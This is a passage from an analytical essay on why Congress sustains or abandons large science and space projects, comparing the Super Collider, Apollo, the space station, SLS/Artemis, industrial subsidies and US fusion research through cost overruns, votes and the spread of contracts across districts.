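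Japan was supposed to pay the most, but it wanted firm support from Congress before contributing, and many members of Congress wanted Japanese money before they would give that support. Even the full $1.7 billion would have covered less than a fifth of the remaining $9 billion. Foreign partners might have helped more by making the project politically harder to cancel, since Congress would have been breaking commitments to allies. But Congress was divided about having partners at all, because many members wanted foreign money without giving up jobs or technology in return.

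Many physicists in other fields opposed the collider. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, told Congress in 1989 that his field produced more practical benefits per dollar. Nicolaas Bloembergen, another laureate, rejected a claim that accelerator research had made magnetic resonance imaging possible. A deputy energy secretary had even credited the Super Collider's own magnets with making it possible.

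Anderson's testimony did not stop the House from backing the collider overwhelmingly that year. The objections became stronger after a 1990 budget law capped domestic spending, because a dollar for the collider was now more likely to come from other research. AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993) records that by June 1993 Sherwood Boehlert, a leading opponent, was citing Nobel laureates on the House floor. This probably made it easier for members to vote against the project without seeming hostile to science. But the dissenting physicists gained little, since ending the collider did not lead to more money for other areas of physics, according to the American Physical Society's history *October 1993*.

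#### The states that lost

The House voted 330 to 93 for construction seven months after Texas was chosen as the site. That vote contradicts the simple version of a popular explanation, that other states lost interest once Texas had won. Tom Bevill of Alabama, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the collider's spending bill, had expected them to. But in 1989 members from other states could still hope for contracts. A Pennsylvania critic, for example, became quieter while two companies based in his state were competing for work.

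By 1993 it was clearer who had gained from the project. AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) lists the members who supported it that June. They include 28 of the 30 Texans, but only 14 of the 69 members (20%) from the six other states with finalist sites, including only one of Michigan's 16. In the remaining 43 states, about 31% of members supported it. Resentment at losing may explain part of the gap, though these states differed in other ways too. All seven Alabama members voted for the collider, although their state had not been a finalist. Bevill was by then a supporter, and his colleagues had reason to stay on good terms with him.

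The end of the Cold War and the fight over the deficit therefore best explain the timing. The rising cost estimate made the collider an obvious target for cuts, and its contracts were spread too narrowly to win it enough defenders.

### Overruns in other projects

The Super Collider's cost growth was bad but not extraordinary. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who has compiled some of the largest datasets on megaprojects, compared final costs with the estimates on which governments decided to build. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) covers 258 transport projects and reports average overruns, after inflation, of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The average overrun for the Olympic Games was 156%, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016). The Super Collider's estimate grew by 86% between 1989 and 1993, but that figure includes extra inflation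 from the delays, and nobody knows what the finished machine would have cost.

Flyvbjerg has two main explanations. One is optimism, where planners sincerely expect their own project to go better than similar projects have gone. The other is what he calls strategic misrepresentation, where sponsors competing for scarce money deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) points out that on this account a project's particular features hardly matter, because the cause is its promoters' attitudes.

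Critics think that a project's particular features matter a great deal. Peter Love, a construction researcher, puts more weight on changes to a project's scope, design errors and work that builders have to redo. He also objects to measuring cost overruns from the decision to build, when the design may still be rough. Measuring from the signing of construction contracts gives much smaller overruns. That is a fair way to judge a builder, but legislators vote on the early figure, so it is the better starting point for studying political support.

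The Super Collider offers some evidence for each view. Its redesign was a change of scope of the kind Love describes, and sponsors who cared only about hiding costs would hardly have recommended it just as Congress was deciding whether to pay for construction. The omitted $1.2 billion looks more like deliberate understatement, but the department normally left such costs out of its accelerator estimates, and it had disclosed examples of them in its 1991 report. The department also had an $11.8 billion estimate from its own independent staff when it gave Congress the $8.25 billion figure. About $2.5 billion of the staff estimate was for related spending outside the project's official definition, so the comparable figure was roughly $9.3 billion. Optimism explains much of the remaining gap, though the department had an obvious interest in choosing the lower number.

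#### Forecasting from past projects

Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting to correct for optimism. A forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly, instead of adding up the expected cost of each part. The size of the increase depends on how much risk the sponsor will accept. In Flyvbjerg's figures for British rail projects, a sponsor who accepts a 50% chance of an overrun adds 40% to the estimate, while one who accepts only a 20% chance adds 57%. Governments in Britain, Denmark, Hong Kong and elsewhere have used the method.

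Congress had a simple forecast of this kind before the Energy Department chose Texas as the site. In *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1988) looked at the four accelerators that the department had completed in the 1980s. Two had come in on or near budget, and the others had overrun by 64% and 122%. The average overrun across the four was 46%, which implied that the $4.4 billion collider would cost $6.4 billion in 1988 prices, or about $7.7 billion with the department's allowance for inflation.

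This was much closer to the later estimates than the department's $5.3 billion, but it was still too low. Webre warned that four cases were too few to draw a confident conclusion. The average also left out Isabelle, which had no final cost because the government had abandoned it. Forecasts based only on finished projects can leave out the risk that a project will never be finished, which mattered most for the Super Collider.

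Better forecasting also does little to prevent deliberate understatement, because sponsors who want a low estimate can ignore a higher one or choose comparisons that support a low one. The House had the 46% warning eight months before it voted 330 to 93 for construction. A higher official estimate in 1989 might have helped the collider survive by avoiding the later revisions, or it might have stopped Congress from starting the project, which would have saved most of the $2 billion.

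## A rival, a deadline and a finish line: Apollo

The Super Collider lost support when the Soviet Union disappeared, whereas Apollo had won support because of a Soviet success in space. In early 1961 few people in the White House wanted to send anyone to the Moon. Eisenhower had left office without funding it, and in March Kennedy declined to restore the money for the Apollo spacecraft, as the space historian John Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo*. On 12 April the Soviet Union put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Five days later Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in a failed invasion of Cuba.

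On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket builders, favoured a Moon landing because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had. The Soviets would have to develop a new rocket too, so their lead would count for less.

James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wrote the report that Kennedy adopted. They justified the cost on grounds of national prestige and called such projects "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. The fear that the Soviet system might look superior had no obvious test, but anyone could see whether a landing had happened and who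 had done it first.

Congress quickly added $549 million to NASA's budget, with little opposition. Together with an increase made in March, this raised the budget 89% above the previous year's.

### A high price and a loose date

Kennedy told Congress in the same speech that the effort would "carry very heavy costs", and that if the country was unwilling to bear them, it should make that decision that year, as Dreier (2026) quotes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. A NASA working group had estimated the cost at $7 billion that February, but Webb gave Congress a range of $20 billion to $40 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the final cost at $25.8 billion, within Webb's range.

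Webb therefore never had to tell Congress that the total had doubled, as the Energy Department had to with the Super Collider. Parts of the work still cost far more than planned. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, told Kennedy in 1962 that practically every NASA programme so far had cost two to three times its first estimate.

The public deadline, the end of the decade, left room for delay. NASA's internal target was late 1967 or early 1968, but Dryden did not want to commit publicly to 1967 because unexpected problems had stretched earlier schedules. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that at the program's current pace the first landing might not come until 1971. He cut the number of unmanned test flights and had NASA test whole rockets at once instead of stage by stage, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. Without a public deadline, he would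 have had less reason to accept the risk of testing this way. The landing came in July 1969, five months before the decade ended.

### Kennedy's doubts

On 21 November 1962 Kennedy met Webb and other officials to discuss whether to ask Congress for about $400 million more, which might have brought the landing forward by six months. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, made from Kennedy's own tape, Webb calls the landing one of several top priorities and argues for a wider aim, "preeminence in space". Kennedy replies that the government has been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believes it. "I'm not that interested in space," he says. In his view, spending on this scale was justified only by the need to beat the Soviets, who had "made this a test of the system".

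Webb also opposed asking for more money because he thought a rushed request would risk losing the unanimous support NASA had so far received from the House and Senate committees. Kennedy agreed to wait for the next regular budget.

Their disagreement about priorities mattered more in the long run. Preeminence could have justified spending on space indefinitely, but Congress would have had no way to tell whether the country had achieved it. A landing would be convincing proof, but once NASA had provided it, the spending would lose its justification.

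The race was also less even than it looked. According to NASA, there was no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme in late 1962, and Soviet leaders had not yet committed to a landing. Political support for Apollo depended on American leaders believing in the Soviet threat, and enough of them believed in it for a few years.

By September 1963 Kennedy was worried that the programme had "lost its glamour", according to another White House tape reported by the Associated Press (Lindsay, 2011). He told Webb that without a military use it would "look like a stunt" (JFK Library, 2011). He also asked what NASA would achieve while he was president. Webb answered that even if Kennedy won a second term, the landing would come after he left office (SpacePolicyOnline, 2011). Kennedy would therefore have to defend the spending for a landing that eventually took place under Richard Nixon.

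In a speech to the United Nations two days after this conversation, Kennedy proposed a joint American and Soviet expedition to the Moon. He had already raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961, about ten days after announcing the goal. NASA interprets that first approach as a search for a way out of the commitment. A joint mission might have saved money, but it would have removed the rivalry that justified the spending. The proposal brought a backlash from Kennedy's supporters in Congress, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, and Khrushchev showed little enthusiasm.

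Kennedy was assassinated two months later. *Murdering Apollo*, in The Space Review, acknowledges that we can't know whether he would have slowed or cancelled the program. Johnson, the new president, had led the review that recommended the landing, so his own reputation was tied to it. The assassination probably also made Kennedy's promise harder to withdraw. Talk of a joint mission faded within months, and Apollo's funding kept rising.

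### Why the money peaked early

Serious resistance in Congress had begun that spring, when NASA asked for $5.7 billion, 54% more than a year earlier. Eisenhower repeated that Apollo was not worth the taxes. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, argued that unmanned probes could collect better data at about 1% of the cost. W. David Compton describes the dispute in his NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (1989). Congress cut $612 million from the request, but the remaining $5.1 billion was still 39% more than NASA had received the year before.

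The scientists did less damage to Apollo than later scientists did to the Super Collider, probably because NASA, as Dryden reminded Apollo's critics, had not asked for the money mainly on scientific grounds. Even if a critic showed that the science was poor value, the main reason for the spending still stood.

The NASA history *Chariots for Apollo* gives the programme's funding by year. Fiscal years then began on 1 July, so the first landing fell in fiscal 1970.

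| Fiscal year | Apollo funding | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $160 million | – |
| 1963 | $617 million | +286% |
| 1964 | $2,244 million | +264% |
| 1965 | $2,615 million | +17% |
| 1966 | $2,967 million | +13% |
| 1967 | $2,916 million | −2% |
| 1968 | $2,556 million | −12% |
| 1969 | $2,025 million | −21% |

NASA's total appropriation peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, a year before Apollo's funding peaked, and fell to $5.175 billion in fiscal 1966. Stine's figure of $4.5 billion for NASA in fiscal 1966 apparently leaves out salaries and construction.

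Apollo's own budget began to fall mainly because development was ending. Spending on the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the crews to the Moon, dropped from $1,177 million in fiscal 1966 to $534 million in fiscal 1969. Spending on the lunar module, the landing craft that held up the schedule, peaked a year later. The Planetary Society points out that Apollo received its money when its engineers needed it, which few NASA programmes since have managed.

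Politics had more effect on the projects meant to follow Apollo. An agency would normally start a new project as the old one tapered off, but Johnson approved none of NASA's post-Apollo proposals between 1966 and 1968, according to *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2014). The Vietnam War and Johnson's Great Society domestic programmes were competing for the same money. In August 1967 Johnson accepted deep cuts to NASA's budget request and warned that the federal deficit might reach $29 billion rather than the forecast $8.1 billion.

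That budget was also the first after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967 and delayed the schedule by more than a year. Congress cut the Apollo request by only 2%, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. It cut space science by 22% and Apollo Applications, a plan for further missions using Apollo equipment, by 31%.

The same Congress made all these cuts to the same agency in the same year, so they are good evidence that the landing had protection NASA's other work lacked. Some of that protection may have come from how far Apollo had advanced. By the end of fiscal 1967, Congress had provided about 70% of the money Apollo would receive up to mid-1969, so even a legislator who regretted the project had a reason to fund the rest.

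### What the polls found

Apollo is more popular in memory than it was at the time. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) gathers surveys from Gallup, Harris and other pollsters.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was Apollo worth the cost? | A majority said yes only in July 1969, and then only 53% |
| "Would you favor or oppose" government spending to send astronauts to the Moon? | More than half were in favour only in October 1965 |
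| Is the government spending too much on space? | Between 45% and 60% said yes throughout the 1960s |
| Should the government change the space budget? (summer 1965) | One third wanted a cut, 16% an increase |
| The same question, about three and a half years later | 40% wanted a cut, 14% an increase |

Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 1965, for example, more people thought the government was spending too much on space than called for a cut. Some may have disliked the expense without wanting to stop a project already under way. But none of the questions showed lasting majority enthusiasm, even when funding was growing fastest.

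This supports the view that agreement among political leaders sustained Apollo. Cowing (2018), in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, quotes the abstract of a later study in which Launius concluded that NASA had depended on a small base of supporters and that public support mattered less than most people thought. Logsdon likewise finds that Kennedy paid little attention to polls showing that most people opposed the expense.

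Apollo was kept funded by agreement among two presidents, NASA's leaders and the members of Congress who controlled the project's budget. "Elite agreement" is too broad a term for this, because a former president, the Senate Republicans' policy committee and many leading scientists opposed the project or the priority it was given.

Some of those members also had local reasons. NASA put its new spacecraft centre in Houston, whose congressman, Albert Thomas, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the agency's budget. Across the country, the number of contractor employees on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Those jobs gave many people a stake in the work, but they did not prevent the 1967 cuts.

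Public opinion had more influence once the threat had faded. In January 1970 Nixon told NASA's head, Thomas Paine, that polls and conversations had persuaded him that people wanted cuts to the space program. Kennedy could have cited similar polls in 1961, but he had a foreign policy reason to override them, which Nixon thought he lacked.

### After the landing

On 4 August 1969, about two weeks after the first Moon landing, NASA presented a plan to send people to Mars, with the crew leaving Earth on 12 November 1981. Nixon's administration rejected the plan within six months. In March 1970, Nixon announced that space spending would have to fit within "a rigorous system of national priorities", which ended Apollo's special status.

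NASA cancelled three landings that year, first Apollo 20 and then two more in September. The NASA history *Moonport* reports that Apollo's budget had dropped by nearly half, to less than $1 billion. Before the September decision, two scientific advisory boards had urged NASA to fly all six remaining missions. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* explains that Paine rejected their advice because he wanted to save money for whatever programme came next. NASA had already spent heavily on developing the Saturn V, and the unused rockets became museum exhibits.

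The continuation rule from earlier, *pV* + *K* > *C*, shows why a proven and partly paid-for programme could lose support. The remaining cost of another landing, *C*, was low compared with the cost of the first, but another landing could add little political value, *V*, because most of that value had come from reaching the Moon before the Soviets. The near-fatal accident on Apollo 13 in April 1970 also changed the political risk, because flying again might kill a crew, while stopping would disappoint scientists and contractors.

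In 1971 Nixon tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 as well, partly because he feared an accident in an election year, according to The Space Review's account of Logsdon's book *After Apollo?*. His advisers talked him out of it, as Logsdon writes in *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (2014). The last crew left the Moon in December 1972. NASA wrote in its 1973 budget proposal that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and that the program needed no further funding.

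A specific goal protects a project until it is met, but gives no reason to continue afterwards. In Apollo's case, politicians had only ever felt bound to protect the landing. NASA's share of non-defence discretionary spending, the civilian money that Congress votes on each year, fell from 19% in 1966 to just above 8% when Nixon took office, and then to about 6% by mid-1973. Most of the decline therefore came before the first Moon landing. The Space Review quotes Logsdon's verdict that the retreat "had several parents, not just Richard Nixon".

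Nixon approved the space shuttle in January 1972. George Low, a senior NASA official, had argued that it would keep astronauts flying "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". The shuttle had no finish line, and it flew until 2011. But in 1971 most members of a White House science panel had doubted that it could succeed without a long-term commitment like the one behind Apollo. Logsdon argues that NASA's ambitions exceeded its budget in the decades that followed. He blames Nixon's decisions for much of this, but allows that Nixon may have judged correctly what the public was willing to pay for.

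## Spreading contracts across districts: the space station, Artemis and industrial subsidies

The space programmes that followed Apollo had no race to win, so their supporters needed other reasons for Congress to keep funding them, such as jobs. Winning legislators' votes by placing jobs and contracts in their districts is called distributive politics.

An agency divides a project among a few main companies, called prime contractors. Each buys parts and services from subcontractors, which have suppliers of their own, so firms in dozens of states end up with some of the work. Those firms, along with unions and local officials, tell their representatives what the district would lose if the project ended. The representatives then defend the project in each budget. A legislator whose district has no contracts may still vote for it in return for help with something else.

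Suppose a project costs $2.1 billion a year and all 435 House districts pay equally. Each district contributes about $4.8 million, or $8 a resident if 600,000 people live there. A district with $10 million of contracts gains more than it pays, and the workers know it, while people elsewhere hardly notice the $8. The budget could fund contracts of that size in 210 districts, just short of a House majority. If five districts received all the money, the other 430 would be net losers. The political damage from stopping, *K* in the continuation rule, therefore depends on the number of legislators hurt as well as the number of jobs lost.

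### The House votes of June 1993

On 23 June 1993 the House voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to remove nearly all the space station's funding from a NASA authorization bill. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Super Collider.

| House vote | Station: keep–end | Super Collider: keep–end |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1992 | 237–181 | 181–232 |
| 23 and 24 June 1993 | 216–215 | 150–280 |
| 28 June 1993 | 220–196 | – |
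| June 1994 | 278–155 | – |

The one-vote win did not settle the station's funding, because an authorization provides no money. The House voted on the funding on 28 June, and the station won by 24 votes. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) mentions a day of telephone calls by NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, and absences during an unusual Monday session. The absences probably mattered more than the calls, since the station gained only four votes while its opponents lost 19.

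Lawmakers blamed the station's one-vote margin on the deficit and on 114 new members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). But the collider got 66 fewer votes from the same House a day later, under the same budget pressure. President Clinton had endorsed both projects, though his administration lobbied hard for the station.

*Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* (Handberg, 2001) attributes the difference to contracts. NASA had spread the station's work nationally, while the collider looked like a Texas project. The delegations from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the station work was concentrated, supported the station almost unanimously. Contracts evidently helped, but they didn't guarantee support. California companies held station contracts worth more than $6 billion, yet 18 of the state's 52 members voted to end the project. One of them,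 Anthony Beilenson, said that many station workers lived in his district but that he didn't think the spending was wise.

Clinton had also given NASA 90 days to find a cheaper design for the station, and he endorsed a slimmed-down version before the vote. This gave wavering members a reason to allow the project another year. Louis Stokes, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, said his support depended on immediate management changes (AIP, *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations*, 1993). But the redesign explains little of the gap in votes between the station and the collider, because the station had already won 56 more votes in 1992 with the older, more expensive design.

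Russia's entry came too late to explain the June votes. The White House announced a preliminary agreement with Russia on 2 September 1993, and the partners issued a formal invitation in December. But Japan, Canada and nine European countries had been partners since 1988 and had promised $8 billion of hardware, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Space Stations* (Smith, 2005). By 1992 the collider's only foreign pledge was $50 million of equipment and work from India, according to Kevles. The older partnerships and the spread of contracts were both in place before the votes, and two projects are too few to separate their effects. The station also had an emotional appeal that the collider lacked, because many members thought the vote would decide whether Americans kept flying in space.

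Russia matters more to the result in June 1994, when a House with almost the same members backed the station by a margin of 123 votes. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) credits the redesign, cost-cutting and the Russian agreement, along with intensive lobbying. By then the White House was calling the station a diplomatic tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding for Space Station Survives House Vote* (1994). But after an earlier hearing, AIP had suggested that Russian participation might instead give opponents the last few votes they needed.

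Congress defeated 22 attempts to end the station in NASA funding bills between 1991 and 2000. Crews have lived aboard since November 2000.

### A rocket written into law

In 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, his predecessor's Moon programme, and relying more on private companies to carry astronauts. Congress responded by passing a NASA authorization act that ordered a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and continued work on a crew capsule, Orion. The act set minimum lifting capacities and told NASA to use existing contracts, workers and shuttle parts where practicable. Shuttle and Constellation contractors therefore had a claim on the new work before NASA had settled the design. NASA later advertised that the work involved more than 1,000 suppliers in over 40 states.

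The act passed the House by 304 to 118, under a procedure that required two-thirds. Machay and Steinberg (2020), in *NASA Funding in Congress*, tested whether contracts predicted votes on this and four other space bills. For the NASA authorization acts of 2000 and 2010, each extra $10 of NASA contracts per resident of a state was associated with a roughly three-percentage-point higher chance that its members voted yes. They found no such link for two commercial launch bills, which had little effect on NASA's spending. Distributive politics predicts this pattern, but contracts were a poor guide to individual votes in 2010. Their model classified 72.5% of those votes correctly, compared with 72.0% for guessing that everyone voted yes.

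Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. That year NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four missions in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, would cost $4.1 billion to launch. That figure covered the rocket, capsule and ground systems, but not the money already spent developing them. A 2023 audit found that four contracts for engines and boosters had grown from $7 billion to at least $13.1 billion.

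Citing such costs, the White House proposed in its fiscal 2026 request to end SLS and Orion after three flights and pay for commercial replacements, as quoted in Hill Heat's *Senate Appropriations Committee* (2025). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, where NASA trains its astronauts, responded with an amendment to the party's main tax and spending bill that added about $10 billion for NASA, including $4.1 billion for the rockets for the fourth and fifth Artemis missions. The bill also set aside money to move a retired space shuttle from the Smithsonian to Texas, according to The Spokesman-Review. President Trump signed it in July 2025, so the rocket had several years of funding before Congress had written the regular budget.

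Regular appropriations followed the same pattern. Fiscal 2026 funding included $1.44 billion for Orion and $2.33 billion for SLS, according to The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill*. For fiscal 2027, House appropriators proposed $2.6 billion for SLS, over $1 billion more than NASA had requested. About $1 billion of the $2.6 billion would come from the 2025 law. They also proposed barring NASA from moving the money until a commercial alternative "is proven to meet or exceed" what SLS and Orion can do, according to ISS Tracker's *House appropriators approve spending bill that keeps NASA budget flat*.

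In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed $24.9 billion for NASA, about a third more than the White House had requested. This included $8.3 billion for Artemis, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither chamber had passed its version when *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* appeared in mid-November, and NASA entered December on stopgap funding.

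Besides jobs, rivalry with China and the rocket's success help explain this support. The Senate summary twice mentions winning "the race against China to the Moon", and a similar rivalry once helped Apollo. In April 2026 the rocket sent the Artemis II crew around the Moon and they returned safely. No commercial system had yet carried people that far, so a legislator with no contractors to protect could reasonably hesitate to retire the rocket. But neither reason explains why Congress specified shuttle parts and contractors in 2010, when the rocket did not exist.

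### One law, two subsidies

The law that rescued SLS in July 2025 also cut back the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats passed in 2022. By common estimates, about 80% of the private investment announced under those credits was in Republican-held districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter urging colleagues to keep energy credits. Yet only two Republicans voted against the final bill, which passed the House by 218 to 214. At least 19 of the 21 therefore voted for it, although two more defections would have produced a tie and defeated it.

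The law ended the credit for new electric cars on 30 September 2025. Wind and solar projects could still qualify for their main credits if construction began by 4 July 2026. Projects that started later had to be operating by the end of 2027.

This happened partly because members did not vote on the credits alone. The bill extended the 2017 tax cuts and was Trump's main legislative priority, so a Republican who wanted to save a battery factory would have had to oppose the party's whole programme. The energy cuts also saved roughly $500 billion over ten years, which helped pay for the rest of the bill. No Republican had voted for the credits in 2022, so none had a record of support to defend.

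The local benefits may also have been weaker than the investment totals suggested. Many factories were still being planned or built and had few permanent workers. Companies claimed the credits through the tax system, so representatives could not easily present the money as their own achievement. *Decentralizing Pork*, a study of transport and other spending bills, proposes that members may oppose laws that would benefit their own districts if those laws give state officials control over the money. The theory concerns federal programmes run by states, so it bears only indirectly on tax credits.

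Distributive politics still protected some subsidies. Congress kept support for nuclear power and carbon capture, as well as most of the credit for manufacturing batteries and solar components, with new limits on Chinese involvement. Organised industries defended these subsidies. Car buyers, who were scattered across every district, lost their credit within three months.

Chip subsidies did better under the same law. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for semiconductor factories and a 25% tax credit. In March 2025 Trump called the act a "horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress instead raised the tax credit to 35% in July.

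Both subsidies had put investment in Republican areas, so geography alone can't explain the different results. The CHIPS Act had passed with the votes of 24 House Republicans and 17 Republican senators, and its supporters wanted to reduce dependence on factories in Taiwan, which China claims. The grants also had legal protection, because Congress had appropriated the money in the original act and the Biden administration had signed contracts for about $33 billion of it before leaving office. Those contracts could protect existing grants but gave Congress no reason to increase the tax credit, so the national security argument probably explains the increase better.

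The grants survived, but the new administration changed their terms without a vote in Congress. Intel had won an award of up to $7.9 billion in November 2024 and had received $2.2 billion of it. In August 2025 the company agreed to give the government shares in return for the unpaid $5.7 billion and another $3.2 billion from a programme to make chips for the military. The government acquired 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of about 10%.

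Under the deal, the government gave up its rights to reclaim the grants and to share in profits from the subsidised projects, so it lost some of its power to insist that Intel build what it had promised. Intel had already postponed its Ohio plant to 2030 or later. Supporters of the deal could still say that taxpayers would now share in any gains. Spreading factories across states can make legislators reluctant to repeal a subsidy, but it gives them little control over how the executive uses that subsidy.

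### The price of broad support

Spreading contracts to win broad support tends to make a project more expensive. Each extra contractor adds a contract to manage and another place where parts have to fit together. In 1993 an expert panel recommended that the station have one prime contractor instead of three, and 30% fewer managers. According to Smith, spending on the station had reached $11.4 billion by then, most of it on designing and redesigning. NASA had built little hardware and launched none.

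The official estimate for building the station's 1993 design rose from $17.4 billion to between $24.1 billion and $26.4 billion by 2000. As costs grew, NASA moved $462 million from the station's science budget into construction over three fiscal years. Research was the station's official purpose, but legislators whose districts held construction contracts had a stronger reason to protect the construction money than the experiments.

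Congress had expected that using existing parts in SLS would save time and money. The 2023 audit concluded that the savings had not appeared, because updating old components and combining them with new ones was harder than NASA had assumed. A design chosen only for cost might also have run into trouble, but the 2010 act made it harder for NASA to drop an old part or supplier once the difficulty became clear. The House's proposed ban on moving SLS money would make it harder to switch to another rocket.

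Such designs can still change when the main contracts survive. In 2026 NASA cancelled several planned additions to Artemis, and House appropriators endorsed the revised plan and increased funding for SLS. NASA was still revising the programme in October to improve its chances of a 2028 Moon landing, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Contracts for the abandoned hardware had reached $5.9 billion by the time of the cancellations, according to an inspector general's memo reported in Dinner's *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (2026). One item, an adapter to connect parts of the rocket, was on course to cost nearly half a billion dollars.

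## Distant payoffs and treaty commitments: fusion research and ITER

The American government has funded fusion research since 1951, but fusion has not yet supplied any electricity to the grid. Researchers aim to release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They must heat this fuel to about 100 million °C, which turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container could hold. Most government programmes hold the plasma with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, which Soviet physicists developed.

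Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion power a plasma produces divided by the power used to heat it. A Q of 1 is breakeven, and a power plant would need more than 10.

### Five plans and one act of Congress

In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Energy Department, worked out how the finish date for fusion would depend on the fusion budget. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* sets out five alternatives, called "Logics", each leading to a demonstration power plant. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from fiscal 1978 until the plant starts.

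| Plan | Demonstration plant | Total cost | Most expensive year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | Possibly never | – | – |
| II: moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| V: maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | Over $2 billion |

Plan IV would have finished 12 years before Plan II and cost less in total, because a slower programme has to pay its laboratories for longer. But it needed $949 million in fiscal 1982, compared with $403 million under Plan II, so a legislator facing that year's budget had good reason to prefer the slower plan.

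In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a Congressional Research Service history, Rowberg (2000) describes a similar choice that the Energy Department faced in 1979. A demonstration plant would cost about $12 billion whether it opened in 1995 or 2000, but annual spending would peak at more than $1 billion on the faster schedule and $700 million on the slower one. Rowberg thinks these annual amounts were probably the main reason the department did not pursue the faster schedule.

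Congress then passed a law that set goals for fusion but did not fund them. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. In it, Congress stated that progress was limited by "the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and that the programme's budget would have to double within seven years, not counting inflation. But the act authorized spending only for fiscal 1981 and left the amount to another law. President Carter signed it "with pleasure", according to his statement on the act (1980), four weeks before he lost the election to Ronald Reagan.

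Funding fell short almost immediately. For fiscal 1983, Congress appropriated $466 million, 24% less than the $616 million the act envisaged, according to GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). By then the department had dropped both the engineering machine and the demonstration plant, and planned a single reactor of intermediate size. For fiscal 1988, Congress provided $335 million of the $788 million the act envisaged.

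Rowberg's yearly figures, adjusted for inflation, show that fusion funding fell below even the 1976 Plan II level in fiscal 1980 and stayed there. Between fiscal 1978 and 1998, Congress provided about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the $15.5 billion that Plan III would have spent, both in 1978 dollars.

The fusion budget fell by 45% in real terms between fiscal 1983 and 1990, although Congress never voted against fusion as a goal. Its committees went on praising fusion's promise in the 1980s, in language that had hardly changed since the early 1960s. Oil prices had fallen, and in 1984 officials alarmed the House Appropriations Committee by saying that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. The Department of Energy (1985) explained in a new plan that there was now "less urgency". Endorsing a distant goal commits legislators to very little, so their statements of support are poor evidence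 that they will pay for it.

### A machine that never ran

The Mirror Fusion Test Facility, or MFTF-B, was an experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It used a long tube rather than a doughnut, with strong magnets at each end to reflect the plasma back towards the middle. Construction of an earlier version began in 1977, and the laboratory redesigned and enlarged it after a smaller machine produced good results. It cost $372 million, according to the laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* gives $246 million, and a congressman who defended the machine in 1986 said $350 million.

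On 21 February 1986 about 300 people gathered at Livermore to celebrate the completion of the Mirror Fusion Test Facility. The energy secretary, John Herrington, congratulated them by letter but wrote that "budget pressures dictate that we must put it into standby". The government shut the project down the same day, according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*. Nobody ever ran the machine, and the laboratory scrapped most of it in 1998.

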